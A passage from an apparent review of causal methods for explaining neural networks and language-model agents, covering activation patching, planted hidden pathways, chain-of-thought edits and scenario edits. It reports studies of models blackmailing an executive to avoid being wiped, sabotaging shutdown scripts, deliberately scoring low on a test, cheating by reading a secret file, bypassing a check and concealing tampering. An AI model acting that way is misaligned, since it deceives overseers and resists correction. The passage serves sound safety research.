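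They demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. From an input *x* it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third, which is *x*. The first value is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Patching from a run with input *x′* along the direction halfway between the first two gives

((*x* + *x′*)/2, (*x′* − *x*)/2, *x*)

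The output is now (*x′* − *x*) + *x* = *x′*, as it would be if the patch had replaced the network's record of its input. But the third value, which normally carries that record, is still *x*.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, an early language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John gives a bottle of milk to, the model normally answers "Mary". Makelov and colleagues measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the average preference, and a larger one reverses it. They patched two places: the neurons of an *MLP layer*, which processes each word position separately, and the *residual stream*, a running total that every layer reads and adds to.

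| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP layer's neurons | −8% | 0% |
| A DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

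They concluded that the direction in the MLP layer worked through a dormant pathway, while the direction in the residual stream was faithful to the model's computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They show that a correct direction can fail the test of removing its disconnected part. In the copying network, the third value is the obvious place to patch, but removing the disconnected part of that direction takes away 80% of its effect. They also interpret the 4.2% in the table as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment, on recalling facts, in which they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for other facts. If someone did establish that a dormant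 pathway existed, Wu and colleagues would consider it interesting evidence about the network's latent structure.

The 80% calculation shows that a large loss of effect isn't enough to discredit a direction, but it doesn't explain why one direction in the MLP layer changed the model's preference when copying the entire layer did not. Makelov and colleagues concede that the roles in their small network depend partly on how the network is described, because rotating the axes makes the misleading direction the normal one. But they argue that in a real language model such a rotation would have to mix the activations of separate components.

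### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain how patching one direction in the activations can have more effect than patching all of them. If one splits the activations into orthogonal directions, the effects of patching each direction approximately add up to the effect of patching everything. So if one direction has an effect of 1.2 and the whole has an effect of 1, the remaining directions must together have an effect of about −0.2. DAS training usually rewards larger effects, so it favours such directions whether or not they isolate the feature more cleanly.

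In six small language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying the whole state at 18,221 places, each a region of a sentence at one layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state, alone or together with one other region, had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess effect disappeared. They therefore recommend reporting the effect of copying the whole state alongside that of any learned direction.

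This comparison measures the size of an effect but not how it comes about. In the copying network of Makelov and colleagues, the misleading direction has the same effect as the whole state, so the comparison would not expose it. Conversely, the residual-stream direction that they consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% versus 123.6%).

### Planting pathways to know the truth

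The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows which successful patches in a real network work for the wrong reason. To avoid this problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used a gender task, in which the model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", and an agreement task, in which it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is".

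Each planted unit computes

*a* = max(0, **u** · **x** − *b*)

where **x** is the input to a later layer and **u** is a direction. The threshold *b* is slightly higher than the largest value of **u** · **x** on any of the test prompts. The units are therefore silent on all these prompts, and the model answers them as before. A patch can push **u** · **x** over the threshold, however, and the unit then affects the answer. By repeating the run with the planted units switched off, Liu and Chen could tell exactly which successes depended on them. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway.

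They first tested whether distance from ordinary activations, measured at the patched site, identifies the successes that depended on a planted pathway. They scored each measure by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect measure has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the measure tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

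On the gender task, distance to the nearest ordinary activation and distance to a flat surface fitted through its neighbours both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Wrong-mechanism successes thus tended to lie closer to the data manifold than genuine ones. On the agreement task, neither measure's AUROC exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, typical-looking change alter the decision, whereas a genuine success often requires a larger one.

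More elaborate measures were inconsistent. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction, ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 across models, tasks and pathways. Grant and colleagues' procedure for the special case where only null-space divergence counts as harmless ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. These results cast doubt on existing software such as *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The library flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance and labels them pernicious if they also have a large effect. It could easily overlook a patch that looks ordinary but works through an unused pathway.

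### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen propose looking at the layers after the patch instead. They record the range of each later MLP neuron in ordinary runs that end with the same answer as the patched run. They then repeat the patched run while keeping every such neuron within its range, and calculate the *Hidden-Pathway Contribution*:

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) · (LD − LD_Π)) / median |LD(*x*)|

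LD is the model's margin between the two answers after the patch, LD_Π is the margin with the neurons kept in range, and the denominator is the typical size of the margin in ordinary runs. Suppose the margin for "she" is 5 after the patch and 1 with the neurons kept in range, and ordinary margins are about 4. The HPC is then (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so unusual activity added as much to the margin for "she" as the entire margin in a typical ordinary run.

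There were four kinds of planted pathway. The table shows the lowest and highest AUROC among successful patches across all four models and both tasks. The last column shows results for a variant that first moves the later activity onto a surface fitted through similar ordinary runs.

| Planted pathway | Distance to local surface at the patched site | HPC, by range | HPC, with local surface |
|---|---|---|---|
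| New neurons, otherwise silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron driven harder | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons driven harder | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 existing neurons, each kept in its usual range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The first three kinds push individual neurons out of their usual range, which is what HPC detects, so Liu and Chen treat the high scores on them as a check that the test works as designed. The last kind is harder to detect because only the combination of values is unusual, as with the robot's low battery and dark lamp. On the three larger models, the range test scored 0.39 to 0.70 for these in-range pathways. The variant with the local surface scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but only 0.48 on Qwen's gender task and 0.57 on GPT-2's. Liu and Chen regard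 the in-range case as unsolved.

DAS also readily found shortcuts in these experiments. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways of the first three kinds, the pathways supplied most of the margin in 81% to 100% of its successes on the gender task. On GPT-2, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Liu and Chen also barred DAS from the part of the activations that carries most of the genuine signal. It still succeeded sometimes, and even with the penalty, at least 92% of those successes on the gender task came mainly from the planted pathways.

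### How often it happens in unmodified models

A planted pathway shows what a test can detect, but not how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the range test to the original models and counted successes with an HPC above 1. For standard patching methods, the rate of such successes was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Pythia-6.9B, they also prevented DAS from using the most variable direction in the activations and the direction it had previously found. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1.

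In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task exceeded the threshold when DAS was restricted in this way. All of them came from patches at the last word of the prompt and involved normally active neurons working outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the true mechanism is unknown. Later layers may also react to the clamping itself, which can exaggerate how much an answer depended on unusual activity.

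The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds but at most 2.6% for the in-range kind. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position. It doesn't cover attention, which moves information between words. At the 4,300 places where Tanyel and Ayvaz found an effect from DAS but not from the whole state, holding attention fixed removed three quarters of DAS's total effect, so their findings don't conflict with the low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia.

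### Judging an edit to an agent

Distance from ordinary data is therefore a poor test of whether an altered internal state can legitimately explain a choice, because a distant state may differ only in ways that don't affect the later layers, and a nearby state may change the choice through a pathway that the network never otherwise uses. A better test is whether the effect runs through computation that also occurs in ordinary runs. If the robot keeps working after the engineer edits its record of the lamp, she should compare its later activations with those from ordinary runs in which it keeps working, such as (60, off). A match would support the claim that the lamp made it dock, but she should still check that the edit didn't also change its record of the battery.

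The mathematics of patching also applies to agents, since the circle argument and the definition of the null-space don't depend on what a network does. An experimenter can also measure the margin between two actions an agent could choose at a given moment. The rates are much less likely to carry over, because they come from short prompts with two possible answers, almost all given to models without training to follow instructions. Liu and Chen made one small comparison with an instruction-trained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and found that 1 of 599 successful patches exceeded the threshold. They gave the model plain text to continue, rather than a conversation or a task with tools.

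An agent also encounters a far wider range of situations. A neuron that is inactive on thousands of sentences about kings and cabinets may fire regularly when the agent writes code or plans a route. The engineer should measure the ordinary ranges on the agent's own runs, including rare but normal situations, or she may mistake a rarely used mechanism for a hidden pathway.

If an edit makes the robot keep working instead of docking, its battery runs lower and it meets states it would otherwise have avoided, so its later actions reflect both the edit and the new situation. A researcher can separate the two by making the edit at a single step, recording the next action, and then running the unedited network from the situation that follows. If the robot has a memory, she also has to restore its unedited contents, because a change to the memory that had no effect at first could still alter a later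 choice.

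## Changing the reasoning an agent writes before it acts

Many agents now run on language models that write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Each sentence becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards, so an investigator can change a sentence and see whether the action changes, without directly editing the network's activations.

A researcher can write the new sentence in the model's reasoning herself, which lets her decide exactly what it says but may give the model reasoning it would never produce. If she has the model write the sentence instead, the text stays realistic, but she can test only what the model happens to write.

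### Early tests with edited reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether written reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reaches its answer. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and changed its reasoning in four ways:

- They cut the reasoning short, to see whether the model had already settled on its answer.
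- They inserted a mistake written by a second model and let the first model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with dots, to see whether extra computation alone improves the answers.
- They had a model reword the reasoning, to see whether the phrasing carries hidden information.

The reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of algebra problems but on fewer than 10% of questions in three school science sets. Dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording hardly affected it. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the large model's answers less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model.

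Edits like these can make a model seem to rely on its reasoning less or more than it does. A model may notice an inserted mistake and correct it, so its answer stays the same even though it relies on its reasoning. Dots may confuse a model that has rarely seen such text, which Lanham and colleagues suggest as a reason accuracy fell slightly on some tasks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) still replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes, even if it changes only because the dots confused the model.

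### Having the model write the alternative

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite their own reasoning. They used a scenario by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which a model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the model at 5 pm. Some models respond by blackmailing him.

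Macar and colleagues took four publicly available reasoning models and collected 20 chains of thought from each that ended in blackmail. For every sentence, they cut the text just before it and had the model write 100 new continuations. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The importance of a sentence *S*ᵢ is

importance(*S*ᵢ) = *D*_KL[ *p*(*A′* | *T*ᵢ ≉ *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(*A*) ]

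Here *A* is the outcome when the sentence stays in place and *A′* the outcome after the model has written another sentence, *T*ᵢ, instead. The sign ≉ means that the two differ in meaning, which software judges from numerical representations of the sentences. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

*D*_KL[*q* ‖ *p*] = Σₐ *q*(*a*) log( *q*(*a*) / *p*(*a*) )

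The KL divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If there are only two outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 50% to 52% gives about 0.001 nats, a change from 50% to 54% gives about 0.003, and a change from 50% to 90% gives about 0.37.

This measure can miss a sentence's influence, because a model that loses an idea in one place often writes it again later. Macar and colleagues therefore look for the sentence in the new continuation that is most similar to the one they removed. If it is similar enough, they cut the text there and have the model continue again. The number of rounds that the idea survives is its *resilience*. A stricter measure then uses only continuations from which the idea stays absent:

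importance++(*S*ᵢ) = *D*_KL[ *p*(*A′* | *T*ⱼ ≉ *S*ᵢ for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*) ]

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. On the stricter measure, their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. With 100 continuations per sentence, chance could easily shift a rate by that much. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to threaten the executive by email, had more effect. The simpler measure had shown little difference between kinds of sentence.

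Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences work more like rationalisations than causes, though they don't regard the evidence as definitive. The model can still read in its emails that the company will wipe it, so a concern for survival could affect its choice even if the model never writes it down. Testing for that motive requires changing the scenario itself.

The stricter measure may also exaggerate the importance of planning. A model rarely sends a threat without first writing a plan to do so. If one keeps only the continuations without such a plan, most will not end in blackmail, whether or not the original sentence had any special influence.

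### Handwritten, borrowed and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and *off-policy* if not. To compare the two, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. For the off-policy edits, they wrote some sentences by hand and took others from another model or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the on-policy edits, they had the model write possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning. They repeated the comparison in a scenario about whistleblowing.

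Off-policy sentences usually had very little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects and sometimes eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how the text continued immediately after each insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: plan changed | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Whistleblowing: acknowledged | Whistleblowing: ignored |
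|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 64.2% | 9.7% | 26.1% | 70.5% | 3.8% | 25.7% |
| Written by hand | 64.7% | 10.7% | 24.5% | 78.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% |
| Same model, other run | 62.0% | 10.3% | 27.6% | 77.8% | 4.5% | 17.8% |
| Resampled | 67.4% | 21.1% | 11.4% | 87.4% | 5.5% | 7.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less often but changed their plans only slightly more often, so their immediate reactions don't explain the much larger difference in final outcomes.

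The advantage of resampled sentences also depends on the task. On mathematics problems, models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences and 9.2% of handwritten ones, although resampled sentences still had a slightly larger average effect on a five-point scale. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

### Whether resampling is a fairer test

The advantage of resampled sentences must come from their wording or their position. Apart from chance, what a language model writes next depends only on the text so far. If the investigator typed exactly the sentence that the model would have produced at a given point, the possible continuations would have the same probabilities. The advantage at that point therefore can't come from selecting occasions when the model was already turning against blackmail.

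Wording clearly matters. In one example, a model considered whether the executive's lover might have his passcode. The resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative," and the model then tried a different plan. In another, the model ignored the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this," which followed a plain fact from an email. A sentence the model writes itself usually responds to what came before, so it may carry more information than a general expression of doubt.

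Selection can make resampled and handwritten edits appear to differ in effect, because resampling tests only positions where the model itself writes a suitable sentence. Suppose a sentence expressing doubt lowers the chance of blackmail from 60% to 20% in one chain of thought. In another, the chance is 95% with or without such a sentence, and the model never writes one. Resampling can test only the first case, where it finds a drop of 40 percentage points. A handwritten sentence with the same effects, tested in both cases, would give an average drop of 20 points. Macar and colleagues found similar results at randomly chosen positions, but this doesn't remove the problem if the model never expresses doubt at some of them. An investigator should therefore report how often the model produced a suitable sentence, and compare resampled and handwritten edits only where it did.

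Which edit is better also depends on the claim. Testing whether doubt makes a difference when this model expresses it requires sentences that the model would write. But if a company plans to insert a standard warning into its agent's reasoning, the handwritten sentence is the realistic test, and its small effect is the relevant result.

Macar and colleagues use a third kind of edit to study influences that a model doesn't mention. They gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor favoured answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of that chain of thought into a run without the hint, much as activation patching copies internal values, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. The more sentences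 they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, so the hint seems to have biased many small steps. An investigator who replaced one sentence at a time could easily have missed the hint's influence.

### Keeping or redrawing the random numbers

A language model usually picks each *token* (a word or part of one) at random, according to probabilities that the network computes, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Sampling a hundred new continuations after an edit shows how often the edit leads to blackmail, but not what the model would have done on the original occasion with that edit. To answer such questions, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, follow Pearl's method and keep the original random draws when making an edit.

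This requires a way to separate the draws from the probabilities. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed one for studying medical treatment policies, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built it into the software that picks a language model's tokens. The chosen token is

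arg max over *v* of ( log *p*ᵥ + *u*ᵥ ),  where *u*ᵥ = −log(−log *r*ᵥ)

Here *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*, and *r*ᵥ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each token. *u*ᵥ then follows a Gumbel distribution, which ensures that each token *v* is chosen with probability exactly *p*ᵥ. For the counterfactual, one edits the text, computes the new probabilities and reuses the old values of *u*ᵥ.

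Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure but loses everything. They then changed her name to Maeve and had the model generate the story again. It diverged after a few words when the model used new random numbers. When the model reused the original ones, the story stayed the same for longer but ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Since the random numbers were the same, the change of name must have caused the new ending.

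If nobody recorded the random numbers, one can draw values that would have produced the observed text, as Ravfogel and colleagues do. Many values fit, so the result is a set of possible counterfactuals with different probabilities.

### A robot with three actions

Suppose a language model controls the warehouse robot and chooses between docking, working on and calling for help. Its reasoning includes the sentence "The lamp may be faulty", and it works on. An engineer wants to know what it would have done without that sentence. She finds these probabilities:

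| Action | With the sentence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 50% | 60% |
| Work on | 30% | 30% |
| Call for help | 20% | 10% |

If she draws fresh random numbers, the robot will most likely dock. But suppose the software recorded values of *u* of 0.1 for docking, 1.0 for continuing to work and 0.3 for calling. With the sentence, the sums were −0.59, −0.20 and −1.31, so the robot kept working. Without it, they are −0.41, −0.20 and −2.00, so the robot would still have kept working.

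If she doesn't have the recorded values, she can calculate how likely the robot was to do the same again. Because working on has the same probability in both columns, the answer is 1 divided by the sum of the larger probability in each row:

1 / (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2) ≈ 91%

In the remaining 9% of cases it would have docked. The two methods therefore lead to opposite explanations. "Without the sentence, it would probably have docked" makes the sentence look decisive, although docking was also the most likely action with it. Keeping the noise better explains that one occasion, but fresh noise better explains the policy because it shows that the sentence makes docking less likely and a call for help more likely.

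### Other noise models

The 91% figure depends on how the software turns random numbers into actions. Another common method divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per action, each as long as that action's probability, and draws a single number to pick the action. The actions have the same probabilities under this method, but the counterfactuals depend on the order of the intervals.

| Method | Would have docked | Would have worked on | Would have called |
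|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Kept noise, Gumbel-max | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| Kept noise, intervals in the order dock, work, call | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Kept noise, intervals in the order work, dock, call | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Oberst and Sontag show that such noise models cannot be told apart using any data on the system's behaviour. They prefer Gumbel-max because it guarantees *counterfactual stability*, which means the outcome can change only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor than the original outcome's. That is why the robot would not have called for help. With intervals, the outcome can switch to one that has become less likely. However, Chatzi and colleagues note that other researchers think stability needs to be justified for each application.

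An engineer can look up which method a deployed language model's software uses, so the right noise model for a past occasion is a matter of fact. But the order of the intervals is unrelated to the agent's reasons. If the answer changes with the order, the engineer should tell the user that it was partly a matter of chance.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises a different objection. In its example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. Suppose we want to know whether it would also have been cautious with a lion, but in the lion scene option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing each token's noise from the bear scene makes option 2 more likely again, although it now means the opposite. A similar problem arises in long reasoning, where the noise for the two-hundredth token applies to an unrelated word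 once an edit has changed the wording.

Their alternative carries over the meaning of the action, such as "cautious", instead of the token. They tested it by altering a model so that it wrote about women instead of men. The most likely profession in the new biographies differed from the original in 4% of cases, compared with 40% when they kept the token noise. This is an improvement if the user wants the profession to stay the same, but carrying over the profession hides whether the model links gender to profession.

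### Agents that control equipment

When an agent acts on the world, chance also affects what happens next. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) studies an agent that configures a mobile-phone base station. An operator gives the agent an instruction, and the agent chooses the settings, then reports on the network's speed and delays. The operator may later ask what the report would have been after a different instruction.

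The software keeps the agent's random numbers, but nobody records all the chance conditions in the network, such as fluctuations in traffic. Farzaneh and colleagues trained a neural network to infer these conditions from the observed speeds and delays. They then simulated the new settings under the inferred conditions.

In 100 test cases, the new method's average error in predicted speed was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for rerunning the whole system with fresh noise. A language model that compared the reports with the correct one preferred the new method's in 92 cases. The "real" network was a detailed simulation, and the researchers obtained the correct report by rerunning it with the same random seed, which favours a method that keeps the original noise. That is the right standard for an operator asking about a past run, but an operator choosing an instruction for future runs needs results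 from many runs with fresh noise.

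## Editing the scenario to find a language model agent's motive

Editing an agent's written reasoning can't test for a motive that the agent never writes down, such as the concern for survival that *Thought Branches* did not rule out as a cause of blackmail. Investigators therefore also edit the scenario: the instructions, the documents the agent reads and the people it deals with.

It isn't obvious that a language model has motives in the human sense. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate AI misbehaviour, uses "motive" to mean a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many contexts. Knowing the motive helps in choosing a remedy. Suppose a coding agent deletes the program that monitors it. A filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them may be enough if the agent was only trying to make the system faster, but an agent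 that was trying to escape oversight will look for a way round the filter.

### From the transcript to an edit

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, investigated four kinds of suspicious behaviour by language models. Their procedure amounts to six steps:

1. Read many transcripts, including the model's reasoning, and list the motives that could explain the action.
2. Write an edit to the scenario on which two of these motives make different predictions.
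3. Run the original and the edited scenario many times, and compare how often the action occurs.
4. Read the new transcripts to see whether the model understood the edit as intended.
5. Combine edits, because one motive can hide another.
6. Check the conclusion with methods that could go wrong in other ways, such as resampling the reasoning or questioning the model.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a simple example of the second step. The model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library, but errors already in the library blocked its work. In 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would take. If the model was avoiding effort, it should cheat less with fewer errors, and it did. If it mistakenly believed it was supposed to leave the errors alone, it should sometimes recommend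 leaving them when someone only describes the situation to it, but it never did.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. If an action occurs in 65% of the original runs and 35% of the edited ones, about 20 runs of each are enough for a 95% confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero. If the rates are 65% and 59%, about 500 of each are needed. Each run uses fresh random numbers, so the comparison describes the model's policy rather than its choice on one past occasion.

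### The funding email

Singh and colleagues' most detailed case concerns Kimi K2.5, a later model from the same company. The model's task is to improve an email that asks investors to fund a start-up. A legal review in the start-up's files reveals that its main client is a security agency in Myanmar that uses the product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. The email will go out automatically that afternoon. In 65% of runs, the model added a warning about the client to the email. In most of the others, it improved the pitch and didn't mention the client.

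The transcripts suggested several motives: moral concern, legal duty, protecting the investors and protecting the company. They also suggested an *enabling factor*, which makes the model more likely to act on its reasons for disclosing but is not itself a reason to disclose. The factor was that people rarely check the logs of this automated workflow, which the instructions mention and the model often cited. The researchers then edited one part of the scenario at a time.

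| Edit | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Replace the surveillance with unremarkable content | 0% |
| Have the client track vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| Remove the sentence about the automated workflow | 51% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Add a statement that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Move the company from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |
| Warn that disclosure would seriously damage the company | 64% |
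| Warn that disclosure would probably ruin the company | 57% |

The first edit confirms that the model was responding to the surveillance rather than to something incidental in the set-up, but it can't identify the motive because it removes the moral, legal and financial reasons for disclosure together. The switch to vehicles is more specific and lowered disclosure the most of the remaining edits, so Singh and colleagues conclude that ethical concern was the main motive. The workflow sentence behaves like an enabling factor, since removing it lowered disclosure when there was something to disclose, while the rate for unremarkable content was zero with or without the sentence.

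The country seems not to matter much in this table, but that changed once the researchers removed the stronger reasons. They combined the ethical and legal edits, then varied the country and one other sentence, which says that the company's investor materials don't identify the client.

| | Sentence about concealment kept | Sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

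Neither edit had much effect by itself, but together they almost eliminated disclosure. Someone who changes one thing at a time may conclude that neither matters, as with the warehouse robot that docks if its lamp is on or its battery is low.

Another set of edits changed only the email's recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% of those to new investors and 56% of those to a firm that might buy the company. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator, 16% for an internal newsletter and 11% for landlords. Singh and colleagues infer that the model was mainly protecting people who might lose money by acting on incomplete information. If it had wanted to stop the surveillance, it should have told the reporter and the regulator more often.

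This reading is reasonable, but changing the recipient also changes what belongs in the email. An investor, unlike a landlord, expects to learn who a company's main client is. The low rate for landlords may therefore reflect how little the client's identity matters to them, rather than a lack of concern for them. The results for the reporter and the regulator are better evidence, because both would be interested in a client's conduct.

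The model's own explanations were mixed. When it had to justify each change to the email, nearly all its justifications mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law, and 84% mentioned ethics. When it had to rank five motives, it usually put human rights first, which agrees with the results of the edits. After each of 70 disclosures, the researchers asked it whether it had wanted to protect the investors or to have them hold the company to account, and it chose protection every time. They treat these answers only as supporting evidence.

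### What an edit really changes

Singh and colleagues' main worry about their method is that an investigator can't be sure which considerations an edit to the text changes for the model. They seldom got an edit right on the first attempt. For instance, the switch from people to vehicles was meant to remove an ethical problem, but it also makes the client less embarrassing for investors and perhaps less likely to be breaking the law. They checked the model's justifications after this edit. Mentions of human rights disappeared and mentions of ethics fell from 84% to 26%, while the legal and financial motives remained. This supports their interpretation only to the extent that the justifications reflect what influenced the model.

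An edit can also do too little. In another scenario, a model takes a maths test and reads that if it scores above 50%, the developers will remove its abilities instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs. Its reasoning suggested a motive other than self-preservation, because it often seemed unsure whether the user wanted it to do well. When a sentence was added saying that the test was meant to measure its maximum ability, it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. The transcripts showed that the model read this sentence but gave more weight to the warning about high scores. Two more thorough edits, used together, made the user's wishes clearer and reduced the rate to 4.2%. An investigator who stopped after the first edit might have taken the remaining 34.9% as evidence of self-preservation.

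In a third scenario, the edit was a fat-hand change, like moving the player in a video game, because it altered more than one influence on the model's choice. Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number by asking questions that often received false answers, and in 76.8% of runs it cheated by opening the file where the number was stored. When the researchers presented the task as a casual game instead of a serious test, cheating fell to 56.5%. But the model also became more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages cheating. This partly offset the first effect, so the fall probably understates how much the test setting mattered.

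These cases show why making the smallest possible change to the text is a poor way to choose a counterfactual. "Myanmar" and "Sweden" differ by one word, but the legal review also mentions the Rohingya minority and a United Nations accusation against Myanmar. An investigator who changes only the country's name makes the document inconsistent. If she changes everything that depends on the country, the document is consistent but no longer describes the same abuses. She has to decide what else should change, like the engineer who switches off the robot's lamp and must decide what happens to the battery. With a language model, the variable she wants to keep fixed may be something like "the model thinks the user is acting unethically", which she can influence only through words.

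Singh and colleagues recommend testing such variables with several edits that differ in wording but should shift the same belief. In their study of a tampered test, for example, DeepSeek R1 finds a note explaining that an earlier instance of itself made the test too easy, so that nobody could use the results to develop autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 answered no in 46.9% of runs. The rate fell to 7.4% when a human whistleblower had done the tampering instead, while for other models it fell by half at most.

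R1 expressed doubt about the note at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%), which suggests that it didn't trust its own notes more. Removing the note's closing appeal for understanding also made R1 more honest. So did repeatedly regenerating any sentence about the earlier instance's identity, which lowered the rate of concealment to 33.0%. Singh and colleagues conclude that R1 was trying to be consistent with its earlier self, though they acknowledge that they haven't established what this consistency consists of.

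### The dispute over shutdown

How to interpret edits is central to a disagreement about models that resist being switched off. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script so that they could finish. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 such trials with thirteen models. Some models interfered with the shutdown up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly instructed not to.

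*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offers another explanation. The team rebuilt the scenario and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions.

| Version | Runs in which the model asked for the next problem at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to comply | 84% |
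| Instruction that allowing the shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No warning, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% overstates the model's resistance, because the team counted any other next step as non-compliance, including the model's attempts to save its results. The instructions that gave shutdown priority also eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs. The team concluded that the model couldn't tell which of two instructions took priority, and that the scenario provides little evidence of a drive to survive.

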